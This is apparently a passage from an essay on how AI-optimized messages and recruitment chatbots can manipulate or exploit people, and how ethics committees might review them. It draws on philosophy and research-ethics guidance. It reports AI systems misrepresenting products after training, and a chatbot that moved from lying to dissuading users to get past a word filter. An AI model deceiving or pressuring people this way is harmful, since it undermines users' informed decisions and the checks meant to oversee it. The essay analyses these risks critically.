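Klenk thinks the theory is wrong, because people can be manipulated even when they see how they are being influenced. One of his examples is a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she still cancels the trip. Another is Zaire, a marketing expert who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

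The shopping experiments suggest that such cases are common, since many people who noticed the steering, or saw labels on the sponsored books, still chose what the chatbot promoted. But these results don't refute the theory. Its defenders can say that a shopper who notices the steering can weigh it, and that if she gives in, she has been tempted or acted on a bad reason, which is her own doing. They can also say that she noticed only part of the influence. She may see that the assistant promotes one book but not that it attaches a caveat to every other book.

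Klenk has a better argument, which doesn't depend on examples. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, whether a company has manipulated someone depends on how alert she is. When two visitors read the same false deadline and one realizes it is false, the company has treated them identically, but by this theory it manipulated only the one who was fooled. Klenk worries that governments would then find it easier to teach the public to spot tricks than to stop companies from using them. A company or an ethics committee has a more practical problem, because it must judge a message before anybody has read it. Defenders could avoid this difficulty by defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, but then someone has to be trying to hide something.

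### Faulty feelings and indifferent influence

Robert Noggle argues that manipulators try to give people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions, and his theory doesn't require anything to be hidden. A belief is faulty if it is false, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a list of tactics that fit this description, including exaggerating an option's advantages and making someone feel guilty for preferring another.

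This theory accounts for the manipulation of people who know they are being steered, because guilt can be out of proportion even when the person feeling it can see where it comes from. But it is hard to decide which feelings are in proportion. If a patient is considering a trial of a drug that nobody has tried on people before, the hospital can compare his expectations with the results of similar trials, and if he expects a cure, his hope is clearly out of proportion. There is no such check on how much he ought to care about his grandchildren when he decides whether to join the trial.

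One version of the theory defines manipulation as leading people away from what the manipulator thinks they should believe or feel. This fits a dishonest salesman, but it can't apply to the fitness company's software, which has no opinion on how anyone should feel about exercise. A version whose standard doesn't depend on the manipulator's opinion can apply to the software.

In Klenk's own theory, people manipulate when they want someone to do something and pick a method without caring whether it reveals her reasons for doing it. The method may happen to reveal them, but a manipulator would have used it even if it didn't. Klenk first called this carelessness, but he now calls it indifference. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the first word made readers think of lazy people, when manipulators are often clever schemers.

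This theory fits an optimizer more closely than any other theory does, because software that picks the message with the highest predicted sign-up rate is indifferent in this sense. It would show a visitor the line about her knees or a countdown clock, whichever had the higher estimate. Whether the visitor can see what is going on makes no difference.

The theory counts too much influence as manipulation. If the company is indifferent, it is manipulating even the visitor with bad knees, who got a true and useful fact. Klenk can accept this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents who distract a small child to get her coat on are manipulating her, and he suspects that this is often fine. But the theory can't help a company decide which messages to remove, because it puts all of them in the same category. It is more useful for judging the objective that the company gave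 its software.

### Can software manipulate if nobody intends it to?

The copywriter, the engineer and the manager behind the false deadline did not intend to trick anyone. If manipulation requires intent, there may have been no manipulation, even though thirty people signed up and then canceled.

AI researchers have dealt with intent in different ways. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers from Google, quotes Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's description of manipulation as intentional but leaves intent out of its own definition. That definition covers AI outputs likely to change what people believe or do by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage how they decide. The false deadline meets this definition regardless of who wrote it or why.

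Two years later, in the study that tested Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and a partly different team described manipulation as "deliberately" getting around a person's ability to reason. But they measured how often the model's replies contained manipulative tactics, which doesn't require knowing what anyone intended. They also distinguish the harm of being manipulated from any harm that results. They argue that manipulation harms people even if it fails, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves. If they are right, the fitness company's false deadline, which won 60 sign-ups from 1,000 visitors, also harmed the 940 who left.

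*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) identified four aspects of manipulation, which El-Sayed and colleagues list as incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Three of them are easy to find in the false deadline. The software gets a higher reward for showing it, visitors can't tell that it is false, and some of them lose money. Only the intent is in doubt, and it would be odd to excuse the company for that reason, since visitors would be in the same position if the copywriter had meant to deceive them.

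Dropping intent altogether, however, would make accidents count as manipulation. If a bug makes the button for declining a free trial load two seconds late, and some visitors press "accept" in the meantime, nobody has manipulated them. But suppose the company then tests the slow page against a corrected one, and its software keeps the slow page because more people sign up. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post that discusses recommender systems and generative AI, suggests looking at influence that is non-accidental, whether or not anyone intended it. The slow page is no longer an accident once the software has selected it for its effect on visitors.

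Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame and how much. A manager who asks for a fake deadline is more to blame than one who never looked at the messages. But the second manager still chose to ask for as many sign-ups as possible without caring how the software got them, which is enough to count as manipulation under Klenk's definition. If she sees that half of the people who respond to the deadline cancel and leaves it running, she can no longer call it an accident.

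### Choosing between two true messages

A false deadline is easy to classify as manipulation because it is false. An AI optimizing for sign-ups can also use only true statements and select the ones that get people to agree.

Suppose a patient tells the cancer trial's chatbot that he wants to spend as much time as he can with his grandchildren. The chatbot can tell him that trial patients have a scan every four weeks, so doctors would notice changes in his tumor early. Or it can tell him that the trial requires two full days a week at the hospital for three months. Both statements are true and relevant to his decision.

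The hospital tests this on two random groups of 100 similar patients (the figures here are invented). One group reads about the scans and the hospital's parking, and 30 of them agree to join. The other reads about the scans and the two days a week at the hospital, and 16 agree. The messages are the same length, so the difference isn't due to patients losing interest in a longer one. If the groups are typical, about 14 of the 30 agreed only because the chatbot had left out the hospital days. A system rewarded for enrollment would learn to mention the scans and parking and leave out the hospital days.

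Mandava and Millum write that researchers must tell people whatever they have good reason to think could settle the decision. An ordinary leaflet must therefore include the facts that matter to most patients. This patient has told the chatbot what matters to him, and the hospital knows from its own data that the two days a week change many similar patients' minds. It therefore has good reason to think that this fact could settle his decision, and if it lets him consent without knowing it, his consent is invalid even though nobody has told him anything untrue. As a system learns more about people, its owner has less justification for leaving out what they would want to know.

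The hospital might answer that the consent form lists all the visits. If the patient reads and understands it, he is no longer deceived, and his consent may well be valid. But by then he may have told his family that he is joining, and backing out is harder than saying no at the start. That would be close to circumstantial manipulation, in which deception only gets someone into a situation, and he can see the facts clearly once he is there.

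Choosing facts because they move a person can also be plain persuasion. The visitor with bad knees responds to the line about exercises because it answers her worry. If the page also shows her the price and the date of the first charge, the company probably hasn't left out anything that would change her mind, and it doesn't matter much that software picked the line because it sells. The choice becomes manipulative when a message works because of what it leaves out, or because it reaches her when she can't think about it properly.

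### But every message has to be framed somehow

A natural objection is that nobody can communicate without some framing. A doctor has to mention either the scans or the hospital days first, and her choice will probably affect what her patient decides. She also has to use some tone of voice. If choosing a frame is manipulation, then doctors, teachers and charities routinely manipulate people, and it makes little sense to single out chatbots.

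No message is neutral, as the objection says, so a company can't reasonably be asked to find one, and Mandava and Millum don't ask for that. They describe Sebastian, who gives to charity if someone asks him in front of his colleagues, because he values his reputation for generosity. Asking him in the break room when he is already there isn't manipulation, but luring him there with a false promise of cake is. Similarly, a chatbot that answers a patient who writes at midnight isn't manipulating him just because of the hour. Saving the invitation to sign up until then because he is easier to convince when tired is different, since tiredness, unlike Sebastian's reputation, isn't something he would want to base a decision on.

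Mandava and Millum also accept that some manipulative framing is justified. Australia required cigarette packs to be a drab olive green because research had found that young people disliked that color most. A pack's color is no reason for or against smoking, so they count this as motivational manipulation, but they note that people widely accept such measures. Smoking does enormous harm, and informing people about the risks had not reduced it much. The fitness company can't make a similar argument for its late-night messages, because it wants more subscribers and could tell people what the app does and what it costs instead.

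Frames also differ in why they are chosen. A doctor who opens with how many days patients will spend in the hospital, because most of her patients underestimate it, is framing the trial. Software that never mentions those days, because patients who hear about them say no, is framing it too. Only the doctor's choice depends on what patients need to understand. The hospital could apply her standard to its chatbot by asking patients a few questions about the trial after each version of the message and keeping the version that leads to the most correct answers, even if fewer patients enroll.

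## When does tailoring a message exploit a person's vulnerability?

A patient can understand a trial and still agree to it at a time when she would agree to almost anything. Suppose the cancer hospital's chatbot invites a woman to join a trial in the week after her husband's funeral, because people whose recent messages look like hers tend to say yes. She understands the trial and everything the chatbot tells her is true, so if the hospital has wronged her, it has probably done so by exploiting her.

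### Deals that leave both sides better off

To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that the victim sometimes agrees and even gains. Suppose a hiker is lost in the desert and someone charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she would die without it, she is right to pay, and both of them end up better off.

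Most people who write about exploitation think there is something wrong with sales like this one, but they disagree about what it is. If exploiting someone means taking most of the gains from a deal, then the hiker is exploiting the seller, since she gains about $999,000 if she values her life at $1 million, and he gains about $1,000. Some philosophers have also asked how a deal that helps both sides could be worse than no deal. We don't usually blame people who stay at home after a hurricane, so it is unclear why we should blame those who drive in with generators and sell them at inflated prices.

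Wertheimer judges whether a deal is exploitative by its price. He defines a fair price as what something would fetch in a competitive market where nobody lacked information or was under undue pressure. In 1695, John Locke similarly thought it unjust to charge a captain whose ship is in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100.

The fitness company passes this test if similar apps cost about the same, because it charges everyone $15 a month, including a bereaved visitor who subscribes at three in the morning. But an agreement can also be unfair because of how one side obtained it. Wertheimer's fair price is one at which neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's "decision-making capacity" or of special vulnerabilities in their situation. A company can take such advantage of a customer and still charge her the normal price.

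A person can be exploited even when they make a free and informed decision, if the terms they accept are bad. Kipnis (2012), in *Vulnerability in Research Subjects*, gives the example of a patient with a potentially fatal infection. He has to accept the antibiotic, but his consent is valid and he owes the doctor her fee. If she charges an exorbitant price, she has exploited him. Kipnis therefore wants reviewers to worry less about whether desperately ill patients are choosing freely and more about whether the study offers them a fair deal.

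A common design for first-in-human cancer trials offers patients a poor deal. The first patients get doses that researchers expect to be too low to help. They have to leave when their tumors grow, and the trial may end while someone else is improving. Kipnis proposes letting patients whose tumors have grown move up to the next dose once others have tolerated it. That would make the burden fairer, but it wouldn't excuse a chatbot that waits for a funeral before asking someone to enroll. A trial can also ask too much of patients even when the chatbot recruiting for it is tactful.

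Exploited people can be better off than they would have been with no deal and still worse off than with a fair one. The company might defend its late-night messages by saying that it had no duty to write to anyone, and that a customer who likes the app is better off than if she had never heard of it. That may be true, but the company could have made her the same offer at noon. That would have been fair, and the company would have lost only the sign-ups that depended on catching people at a bad time.

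### Who counts as vulnerable?

Research rules usually identify vulnerable people by listing groups. The Common Rule names children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people. An earlier version also named pregnant women. *Vulnerability in research ethics* (Grigis, Beretta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 policy documents from around the world and found that 72 identified vulnerable groups but only 10 defined vulnerability. It says that ethics committees still prefer lists because they are simpler to use.

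Kipnis objects that a list of vulnerable groups doesn't explain what the groups have in common or what a researcher should do about their vulnerability. One could just as reasonably add homeless people, drug users or psychology undergraduates. Kipnis instead describes six reasons a person's consent may not make a study acceptable. The person may be unable to understand or weigh the decision. Somebody with authority over them may want them to join, or they may be too deferential to refuse. They may have a serious illness with no satisfactory treatment, or lack money or medical care that the study would provide. The study site may also lack the resources to run the study properly.

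The first of these can affect people whose judgment is normally excellent. Kipnis interviewed patients and clinicians involved in a trial of a drug to stop premature labor. Women arrived at the hospital while losing a pregnancy and had to decide whether to join a complicated study they had no time to learn about. Nobody would have thought they had trouble making decisions a few hours earlier.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers that people gain and lose as their circumstances change. Palk, Bitta and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, explain how a committee could use her account. The committee first identifies the layers and then asks what would trigger each one, because a layer may do no harm until it is triggered. A psychiatric disorder, for instance, exposes a person to stigma only among people who stigmatize it. The committee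 then prioritizes layers that are likely to cause serious harm, especially those that create further layers. For example, if a man is behind on his rent, a forgotten $15 charge could overdraw his account, and the resulting bank fee would delay his rent further.

*Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19*, a study of the pandemic in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam, found that lists of vulnerable groups were too narrow. The researchers first asked local informants whom to recruit as vulnerable, and the informants named groups such as people with weak immune systems and wage workers. People's stories about their own lives then revealed a much wider range of vulnerabilities, which combined differently in each person.

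*Vulnerability in research and health care; describing the elephant in the room?* (Hurst, 2008) defines vulnerable people as those with an identifiably higher chance of being wronged, or of being wronged more seriously. Being wronged covers more than being harmed. The team behind PREPARED, a research ethics project, asked the World Medical Association to keep the phrase "being wronged" when it was revising its Declaration of Helsinki, a set of principles for medical research, because deceit can wrong participants without harming them.

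Hurst's definition also avoids giving vulnerable people an unexplained extra right. Like every other patient, the widow is entitled to a fair chance to think about the trial. She needs special protection only because the hospital is more likely to deny her that chance.

### Finding a bad week without a name for it

Of these accounts, Luna's best describes what an optimizer can do. The fitness company's records don't list grief, insomnia or debt, but they do show when people visit, how long they pause and what they type. Suppose people who visit the site between two and four in the morning three nights in a row are unusually likely to sign up after seeing a certain message. The software learns to send them that message more often. The company never finds out which of these visitors are grieving, which have a new baby and which are lying awake over a bill. Once a visitor starts sleeping again,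 her data change and the software may stop choosing that message for her.

No list of groups would catch this, because nobody can list in advance who will be having a bad week. Removing health and income from the records might not help either, since the times of the visits could reveal the same information. Luna's committee looks for triggers so that researchers can avoid them, but a system rewarded for sign-ups can find the same triggers by trial and error, and the reward then reinforces their use. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbot learned to treat susceptible simulated users differently in much this way.

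Can a company exploit a weakness that nobody there knows about? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson thinks a deal is exploitative only if it is unfair and the party who gains believes, or ought to believe, that the gains wrong the other person. This view would excuse a company that had no way of knowing it was wronging people. But in the invented example of the false deadline, most people who signed up at night later canceled, while most who signed up by day did not. A company with the same pattern in its own records ought to suspect that something is wrong with its late-night sign-ups.

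### What an average hides

A company may not notice the problem if it looks only at averages. Suppose a message raises the sign-up rate by 1 percentage point among 95% of visitors and by 20 points among an anxious 5%. The average uplift is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 percentage points

For 10,000 visitors, the extra sign-ups divide like this:

| Visitors | Uplift | Extra sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
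| 9,500 who are not anxious | 1 point | 95 |
| 500 who are anxious | 20 points | 100 |
| All 10,000 | 1.95 points | 195 |

Just over half of the extra sign-ups come from 5% of visitors. The manager sees an uplift of 1.95 points, and would see the same uplift if the message had a mild effect on everybody. Comparing men with women or young people with old people wouldn't distinguish these cases if anxiety were equally common in each group.

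Suppose the company also has a plain message that adds 1.5 points for everyone. If it must show every visitor the same message, the first one makes more sales. If its software can choose for each visitor, it will show the plain message to the 95% and the first to the anxious 5%, which raises the average uplift to about 2.4 points. Most visitors now get a better message than before. But only anxious people see the one that works on anxiety, so the people best placed to recognize it as pressure and complain no longer see it.

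However, the table doesn't prove that the company has done anything wrong. The numbers could be the same if the group had bad knees instead of anxiety and the message was the line about knee exercises. In that case, the company would have given 500 people a fact they needed. A company can use a concentrated effect to identify which people to look at, but it then has to find out why the message works on them.

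### Serving a need or using a weakness

Whatever makes a person need something often makes her vulnerable too. Someone who has forgotten her lunch will pay more than usual for a sandwich, and the seller profits from her hunger. Few people would object if the price is fair, because she needs food. Selling her a year's subscription to something else while she was too hungry to read the terms would be different.

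A hospital testing a treatment to help people quit smoking has good reason to tell only smokers about the trial, and this tailoring is useful to the people it reaches. But suppose the hospital's chatbot infers from a woman's messages that she has just smoked again after three months without a cigarette, and invites her to join the trial minutes later. She is ashamed and wants to do something about it at once, so she is probably less likely to ask how many visits the trial requires or whether she might get a placebo.

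The relapse has given her a stronger reason to join, so the hospital could reasonably reply that she needs help now and that an invitation a month later would be no use to her. But the relapse may also have made her worse at judging whether to join. The hospital can offer help when she needs it, without taking advantage of any loss of judgment, by telling her about the trial that night and asking for her answer two days later. If most people who would have said yes that night still say yes after two days, the timing met a need. If most of them change their minds, sign-ups made that night would have depended on shame, and a hospital that refused to wait because it would lose those sign-ups would be exploiting these people.

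The same reasoning applies to the anxious visitors to the fitness site. If the message works on them because it explains how to cancel, which anxious people worry about more than others do, the company is answering their question and should probably tell everyone how to cancel. If it works because it warns that they will regret missing out, the company is using their anxiety to sell the app, which does nothing about the worry that made them sign up.

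### How well can software spot a weak moment?

Recruiters for medical studies already use behavioral data. *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Social Media in the Human Subjects Research Setting* (Coffin, 2025) describes how social media platforms target study advertisements using data such as people's age, income, education and search history. Researchers have also treated changes in online behavior as a sign of depression or secondary trauma. Coffin doesn't report how accurate that sign is, and a pattern that helps track depression across a population may be of little use in judging whether any one person is depressed.

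Shen and colleagues asked AI models to predict how far each person's belief would move in a conversation with a chatbot. The predictions were moderately accurate. They had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes, which means they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models also consistently predicted too much change and others too little. This task is related to recognizing grief or a sleepless night from someone's clicks, but we can't infer from these results how well sales software can do that.

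But an advertiser can profit from visitors' anxiety even if its software is bad at recognizing it. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of the anxious visitors in the earlier example and wrongly flags 10% of the others (these rates are invented). Out of 10,000 visitors, it flags 400 who are anxious and 950 who are not, so most of the people it flags are not anxious. That would be too inaccurate for a medical diagnosis, but the message from the table would still raise sign-ups by about 6.6 points among the flagged visitors, more than three times the average. The advertiser loses little by being wrong about the other 950.

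### The cost of protecting people too much

The same errors matter much more if the company uses the model to protect people. If it refused to sell to anyone the model flagged, it would turn away 950 people who weren't anxious in order to protect 400 who were. Many of those 400 might have wanted the app and been able to decide for themselves.

Medical research has a long record of mistakenly excluding vulnerable people in order to protect them. During early HIV drug trials, prisoners complained that the rules meant to protect them kept them from the only treatments that offered any hope. Kipnis compares this to letting sailors drown because the Coast Guard hasn't approved the life rafts. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) says that excluding vulnerable people by default has left enormous gaps in medical knowledge. The revised declaration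 requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding people against the harms of including them.

Palk and colleagues examined the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from studies of the genetics of psychiatric disorders. These studies need huge numbers of participants and seem to carry little risk, but they sometimes leave out inpatients because getting a committee to approve outpatients is easier. Many people with schizophrenia score as well on tests of their capacity to consent as people without it, and teaching can raise the scores of others. Some inpatients may be in a better state to decide than outpatients, because they are taking their medication and have shelter and support. Excluding all inpatients denies them the chance to take a test that the committee itself accepts. Palk and colleagues also see a risk of exploitation, particularly in poorer countries, so they don't conclude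 that every inpatient should be eligible.

Labeling people as vulnerable can be insulting as well as inaccurate. Bioethics Today's *Human Subjects Research "Vulnerability"* calls it unjustified to assume that pregnant women or people with physical disabilities are especially open to undue influence. *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* warns that the label "vulnerable" is hard to remove and can make existing stigma worse. A person online might never learn that software had labeled her vulnerable.

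Detecting vulnerable people to protect them requires the same predictions that a company could use to exploit them. According to a summary from Munich's Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine, Rainer Mühlhoff and Theresa Willem have argued that advertising medical studies on social media helps platforms train models that predict medical information about all their users. If a fitness company built a detector for anxious visitors, visitors would have to trust it never to connect the detector to its sales software.

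Changing the message is usually better than screening people. If the fitness company dropped the message that plays on anxiety and sent everyone the plain one, it would get 150 extra sign-ups per 10,000 visitors. That is 45 fewer than if it sent everyone the anxiety message, but it wouldn't have to guess who was anxious or turn anyone away.

Sometimes a person says outright that she is having a hard time. If a widow tells a hospital's cancer-trial chatbot about her husband's funeral, the hospital shouldn't ignore it or quietly drop her from the trial. The chatbot could ask whether she would like to talk to a doctor first or hear about the trial again in a few weeks. Even while grieving, she may reasonably prefer to go ahead now, because in a few weeks the trial may be full and her cancer may have grown.

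## Can an ethics committee review recruitment text that changes for each reader?

The hospital's ethics committee would probably be glad that the chatbot offers a grieving woman more time. But committees usually review recruitment messages before patients see them, and the chatbot writes that offer only after she mentions the funeral.

### What committees check now

The main US guidance on recruitment messages is FDA's *Recruiting Study Subjects* (1998), an information sheet that the agency still lists as final. Like HHS, FDA considers advertising the start of informed consent, so it expects the ethics committee to approve advertisements along with the rest of the study.

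Many of the specific rules concern false hope. An advertisement may not claim or imply that the drug is safe or effective for the purpose under study, or promise more benefit than the consent form does. It shouldn't say "new treatment" without explaining that the drug is investigational, because patients would expect an improved product of proven worth. It shouldn't promise "free medical treatment" when the researchers mean only that they won't charge people for taking part. It may mention payment, but not emphasize it with larger or bold type.

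A committee can't check type size from a draft, so FDA wants it to see the final copy of a printed advertisement and the final recording of a broadcast one. The committee should also review how the advertisement is communicated. In general, FDA thinks an advertisement should contain only what people need to judge whether they are eligible and interested, such as the condition under study, the time required and whom to contact.

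HHS issued similar guidance on trial websites in 2005 and last reviewed the page in June 2026. The guidance covers research that the department conducts or supports. A website needs no review if it only lists basic facts such as a trial's title, purpose, eligibility criteria and location, but it needs review if it describes risks and possible benefits or asks for information that identifies the visitor. The cancer chatbot would do both if it explained a side effect and asked for a phone number. HHS wants committees to check that a site presents risks and benefits fairly, and that incentives, including non-monetary ones such as access to services, don't compromise people's judgment of the risks. The guidance isn't binding, and institutions can satisfy the regulations in other ways.

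Universities turn this advice into checklists. Oregon State University requires recruitment material to give the study's title, the lead researcher's name and a contact, and to state clearly that this is research. It bans coupons for the product under study. It also asks researchers to consider what a message reveals about why someone received it. An email that begins "We are contacting you because you attended a support group" may be riskier than a general invitation. Like HHS, the university expects researchers to get later changes approved, with exceptions for some low-risk studies.

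### When there is no final copy

These rules suit a study with a few texts that everyone sees in the same form, and some digital recruitment still works that way. For example, AACI, an association of American cancer institutes, published an account of a cancer center that compared eight advertisements on Meta's platforms between May and September 2025. The advertisements, some with individualistic headlines and others with altruistic ones, were few enough for a committee to read in one meeting.

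Suppose instead that the cancer hospital builds each message from ten elements, such as a greeting, an opening fact and a picture, and prepares three variants of each. That makes

3¹⁰ = 59,049 different messages

One reviewer spending a minute on each version would need about 984 hours to read every version, or nearly six months of full-time work. The committee could instead read the 30 variants and the 405 possible pairs of variants from different elements. It would then catch a picture that makes a sentence misleading, but not an omission from the message as a whole, such as when a message mentions the scans and the parking but not the two hospital days a week. The committee could prevent much of this by requiring certain facts in every version. Oregon State already has a similar rule for social media advertisements that are too short for all the required elements. Researchers must link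 them to a page that has those elements.

A chatbot that writes its own sentences is harder to review because there is no list of variants to check. Even if the committee reads and approves a hundred sample conversations, the next patient will have a conversation that nobody has reviewed.

Researchers who advertise on Facebook already face a smaller version of this problem. Norton, Foran and colleagues (2026), in *NUCATS Recruitment and Retention Meta Advertisements Guide for Researchers*, advise against letting Meta's AI write captions, because it might use wording the committee hasn't approved, such as "earn quick cash". They suggest that researchers write two to five captions themselves. But they recommend Meta's "dynamic creative" option, which combines pictures and texts into versions that the audience is likely to respond to. In the caption form they reproduce, a setting called "Optimize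 text per person" is on. A team could therefore get every caption approved and still leave Meta to decide who reads which one. A team that wants to avoid this has to keep checking its settings, because Norton and colleagues warn that one set of Meta's AI features often turns back on when someone changes a campaign.

Neither FDA's sheet nor Oregon State's checklist calls for researchers to submit the rule that decides who gets a message and when, so committees probably see that rule only if a researcher volunteers it or a reviewer asks. Coffin, who works for WCG, a company that runs ethics committees, wants researchers to disclose which characteristics they target and what data they use, and advises against targeting people by race or health status unless the committee has specifically approved it. A cancer trial can hardly avoid targeting by health status, and a list of approved characteristics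 wouldn't stop software from learning that people are more likely to agree at two in the morning. But a committee can ask about timing without a new regulation. FDA already tells committees to review the mode of communication to judge whether the recruitment procedure is coercive, and the hour at which software sends a message is surely part of that procedure.

FDA's closest precedent for a chatbot is a section on receptionists. The first person a caller reaches often follows a script to find out whether the caller is eligible, and FDA wants the committee to check what happens to the answers, such as whether the site keeps them if the caller hangs up, whether a marketing company collects and sells names, and whether anyone shreds the paper copies. Similar questions apply to a chatbot. If a patient mentions his grandchildren and then closes the window, the hospital should know whether its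 software will store that detail and use it the next time it writes to him. But FDA's examples are all about data, and none covers what a receptionist may say to a caller who hesitates.

There may be a good reason for that omission. Nurses and doctors have always changed their words to suit the patient, and ethics committees approve a procedure and rely on trained people to follow it, rather than approving each sentence. The University of Wisconsin–La Crosse's *IRB Tipsheet* treats an AI tool that answers participants' questions as an extension of the researcher, which suggests that a committee could supervise it in much the same way.

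Unlike a nurse, though, a chatbot can revise its wording according to who enrolled across thousands of conversations. If it gets into the habit of changing the subject when patients ask about side effects, that could affect everyone it talks to, whereas a nurse with the same habit affects only her own patients. One advantage of the chatbot is that the hospital can keep a full record of every conversation.

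### Advertisements that no committee reviews

A recruiter can also avoid review altogether. FDA's sheet deals with advertisements for a particular study, but many recruitment firms, trial sites and patient groups advertise for a database of interested people and match them to trials later. Ivsin (2026), in *Clinical Trial Ads, Informed Consent, And Half-Hearted Regulation*, notes that committees have no authority over these advertisements because they cover more than one study. Ivsin runs a consultancy that helps trials enroll patients, and has the impression that unreviewed advertisements are becoming more common because they are cheaper, faster and subject to fewer rules. The existing rules don't seem to have much effect either, since, according to Ivsin, trial advertisements routinely show the payment in large or bold type.

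An optimizer makes this gap more serious. The cancer hospital's chatbot could invite patients to join a general list of people interested in research, then spend weeks learning which messages make each patient keen on trials. The committee would review only the later message about this trial, and by then the patient may already have decided to join one.

FDA could have addressed this when it updated its informed consent guidance in 2023. It repeated that advertising starts the consent process and added that recruitment materials should be consistent with the consent document. Ivsin doubts that the agency meant the claim about advertising seriously. For example, the same guidance lets committees observe the consent process, which makes little sense if the process begins whenever someone sees an advertisement on Facebook.

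Ivsin leans toward withdrawing the guidance and no longer having committees approve advertisements. FDA has no legal power over how recruitment firms promote themselves, and federal court cases from 2011 to 2015 limited its power over truthful promotion, so it probably can't extend review to every advertisement. Without review, advertisements would probably say more about benefits and pay. Some people would misunderstand a trial as a result, but Ivsin thinks the consent form and the conversation with study staff are there to correct that. Other rules would still forbid outright lies.

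Most people in the industry strongly dislike Ivsin's suggestion because they don't want even more unreviewed advertisements. Ivsin is right that the present system rewards recruiters who avoid it, and the proposal may do little harm for posters, because a doctor can correct a patient who arrives having misread one.

The argument that the consent form protects patients is much less convincing when a chatbot recruits them. Before a patient sees the form, the chatbot may have learned what worries him, avoided the subject and chosen the evening when he said yes. The form will tell him about the days in hospital, but not how the chatbot persuaded him. Correcting people late may also achieve little. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. Many of them may have liked the book anyway,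 but a hospital shouldn't count on a form to undo weeks of persuasion.

A committee could probably narrow the gap without new powers. It can't regulate a recruitment firm's business, but FDA expects it to review the methods researchers propose for finding participants, and buying names from a database is one of those methods. The committee could ask where a trial's referrals will come from and refuse those from any firm that won't show how it persuades people to sign up. This could rule out useful lists that some patient groups have built over many years, because those groups may not have kept their old advertisements.

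### Approving the system instead of the text

A committee that can't approve every sentence can instead approve the controls that determine what the chatbot writes and when it contacts people, though each control has a weakness.

| What the committee approves | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's instructions (its prompt) | An order to keep pressing reluctant patients | Habits the model learned in training |
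| The reward used in training | Training on enrollment alone | Side effects of whatever replaces it |
| The data the chatbot can use | Use of a recent bereavement | Other data that reveal the same thing |
| A list of forbidden claims | "New treatment" or a promised cure | True messages that leave out something important |
| Limits on contact | A fifth invitation, or one sent at midnight | Pressure within a single conversation |

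The AI system's instructions are the easiest thing for a committee to read, but they may be the least informative. El and Zou's sales models misrepresented products more often after training, even though their instructions told them to be truthful. A committee that read only those instructions would have seen nothing wrong. The committee also needs to know what the system is rewarded for. If it is rewarded for enrollment, the committee should ask why the hospital isn't rewarding patients' understanding of the trial instead.

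FDA's rules on wording, however, are easier to enforce in a chatbot than on paper. Software can check every message for the phrase "new treatment" and block any that uses it without saying the drug is investigational. But a word filter can't detect that the chatbot never mentions the hospital days. Filtering can also push a system toward subtler tactics, as when the booking chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues switched from lying to talking users out of their trips.

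Some institutions have started to ask about AI systems in this way. Since May 2026, the University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* has accompanied new questions in the form that researchers submit to its committees. A study's protocol should state whether an AI system is static or adaptive, what data it uses, how people will oversee it and how the team will detect drift in the system's behavior. Researchers need approval before they change how they use AI. A team that uses AI only to draft documents can answer that it isn't using AI in the research, but a chatbot that talks to participants counts as using AI in the research. The university doesn't ask what the system is rewarded for.

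The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) has more detailed questions for committees. A task force of the MRCT Center, a clinical trials policy group affiliated with Harvard, wrote it with WCG. When AI is part of the treatment or procedure under study, the task force wants committees to ask whether it is "locked" or continues to learn, what limits its adaptations have, and what changes would trigger a new review. If the AI's performance slips, researchers may have to return to an earlier version. These questions would also suit a recruitment chatbot well.

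But the task force puts recruitment in a different category, the administration of research, and notes that AI used for this "could fall out of the IRB's purview". That is hard to reconcile with the FDA and HHS position that recruitment is part of consent. The checklist for administrative uses covers bias, fair selection of participants, data security, accountability and human oversight, but has no item on persuasion or undue influence. It also includes an item on how researchers validated the system for its intended purpose. If that purpose is to enroll patients, a chatbot that enrolls many by pressuring them would do well on that item.

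Newer federal documents don't fill this gap. FDA's *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), published in December, covers ways to enroll a more representative population. In April, the agency issued *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), which lists better patient recruitment first among AI's possible uses and asks how to measure gains in "recruitment efficiency". Its examples of where AI might help most are first-in-human trials and dose-finding trials in cancer, which could include the hospital's trial. The agency asked about accuracy, drift, fairness and privacy, but not about undue influence or who should review what an AI tells patients. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, reported in July that companies and academics wanted the agency to clarify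 its aims and set up a governance structure.

### Testing how the chatbot behaves

A committee can also ask for evidence of how the chatbot responds to difficult questions from patients. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions about a study's consent form, and tested whether it declined to answer when it should. They gave it 36 legitimate questions and 100 that it should refuse. Some of the 100 were ambiguous, misleading or outside the form's scope. Others asked for help deciding whether to take part, a decision the researchers thought a chatbot shouldn't influence.

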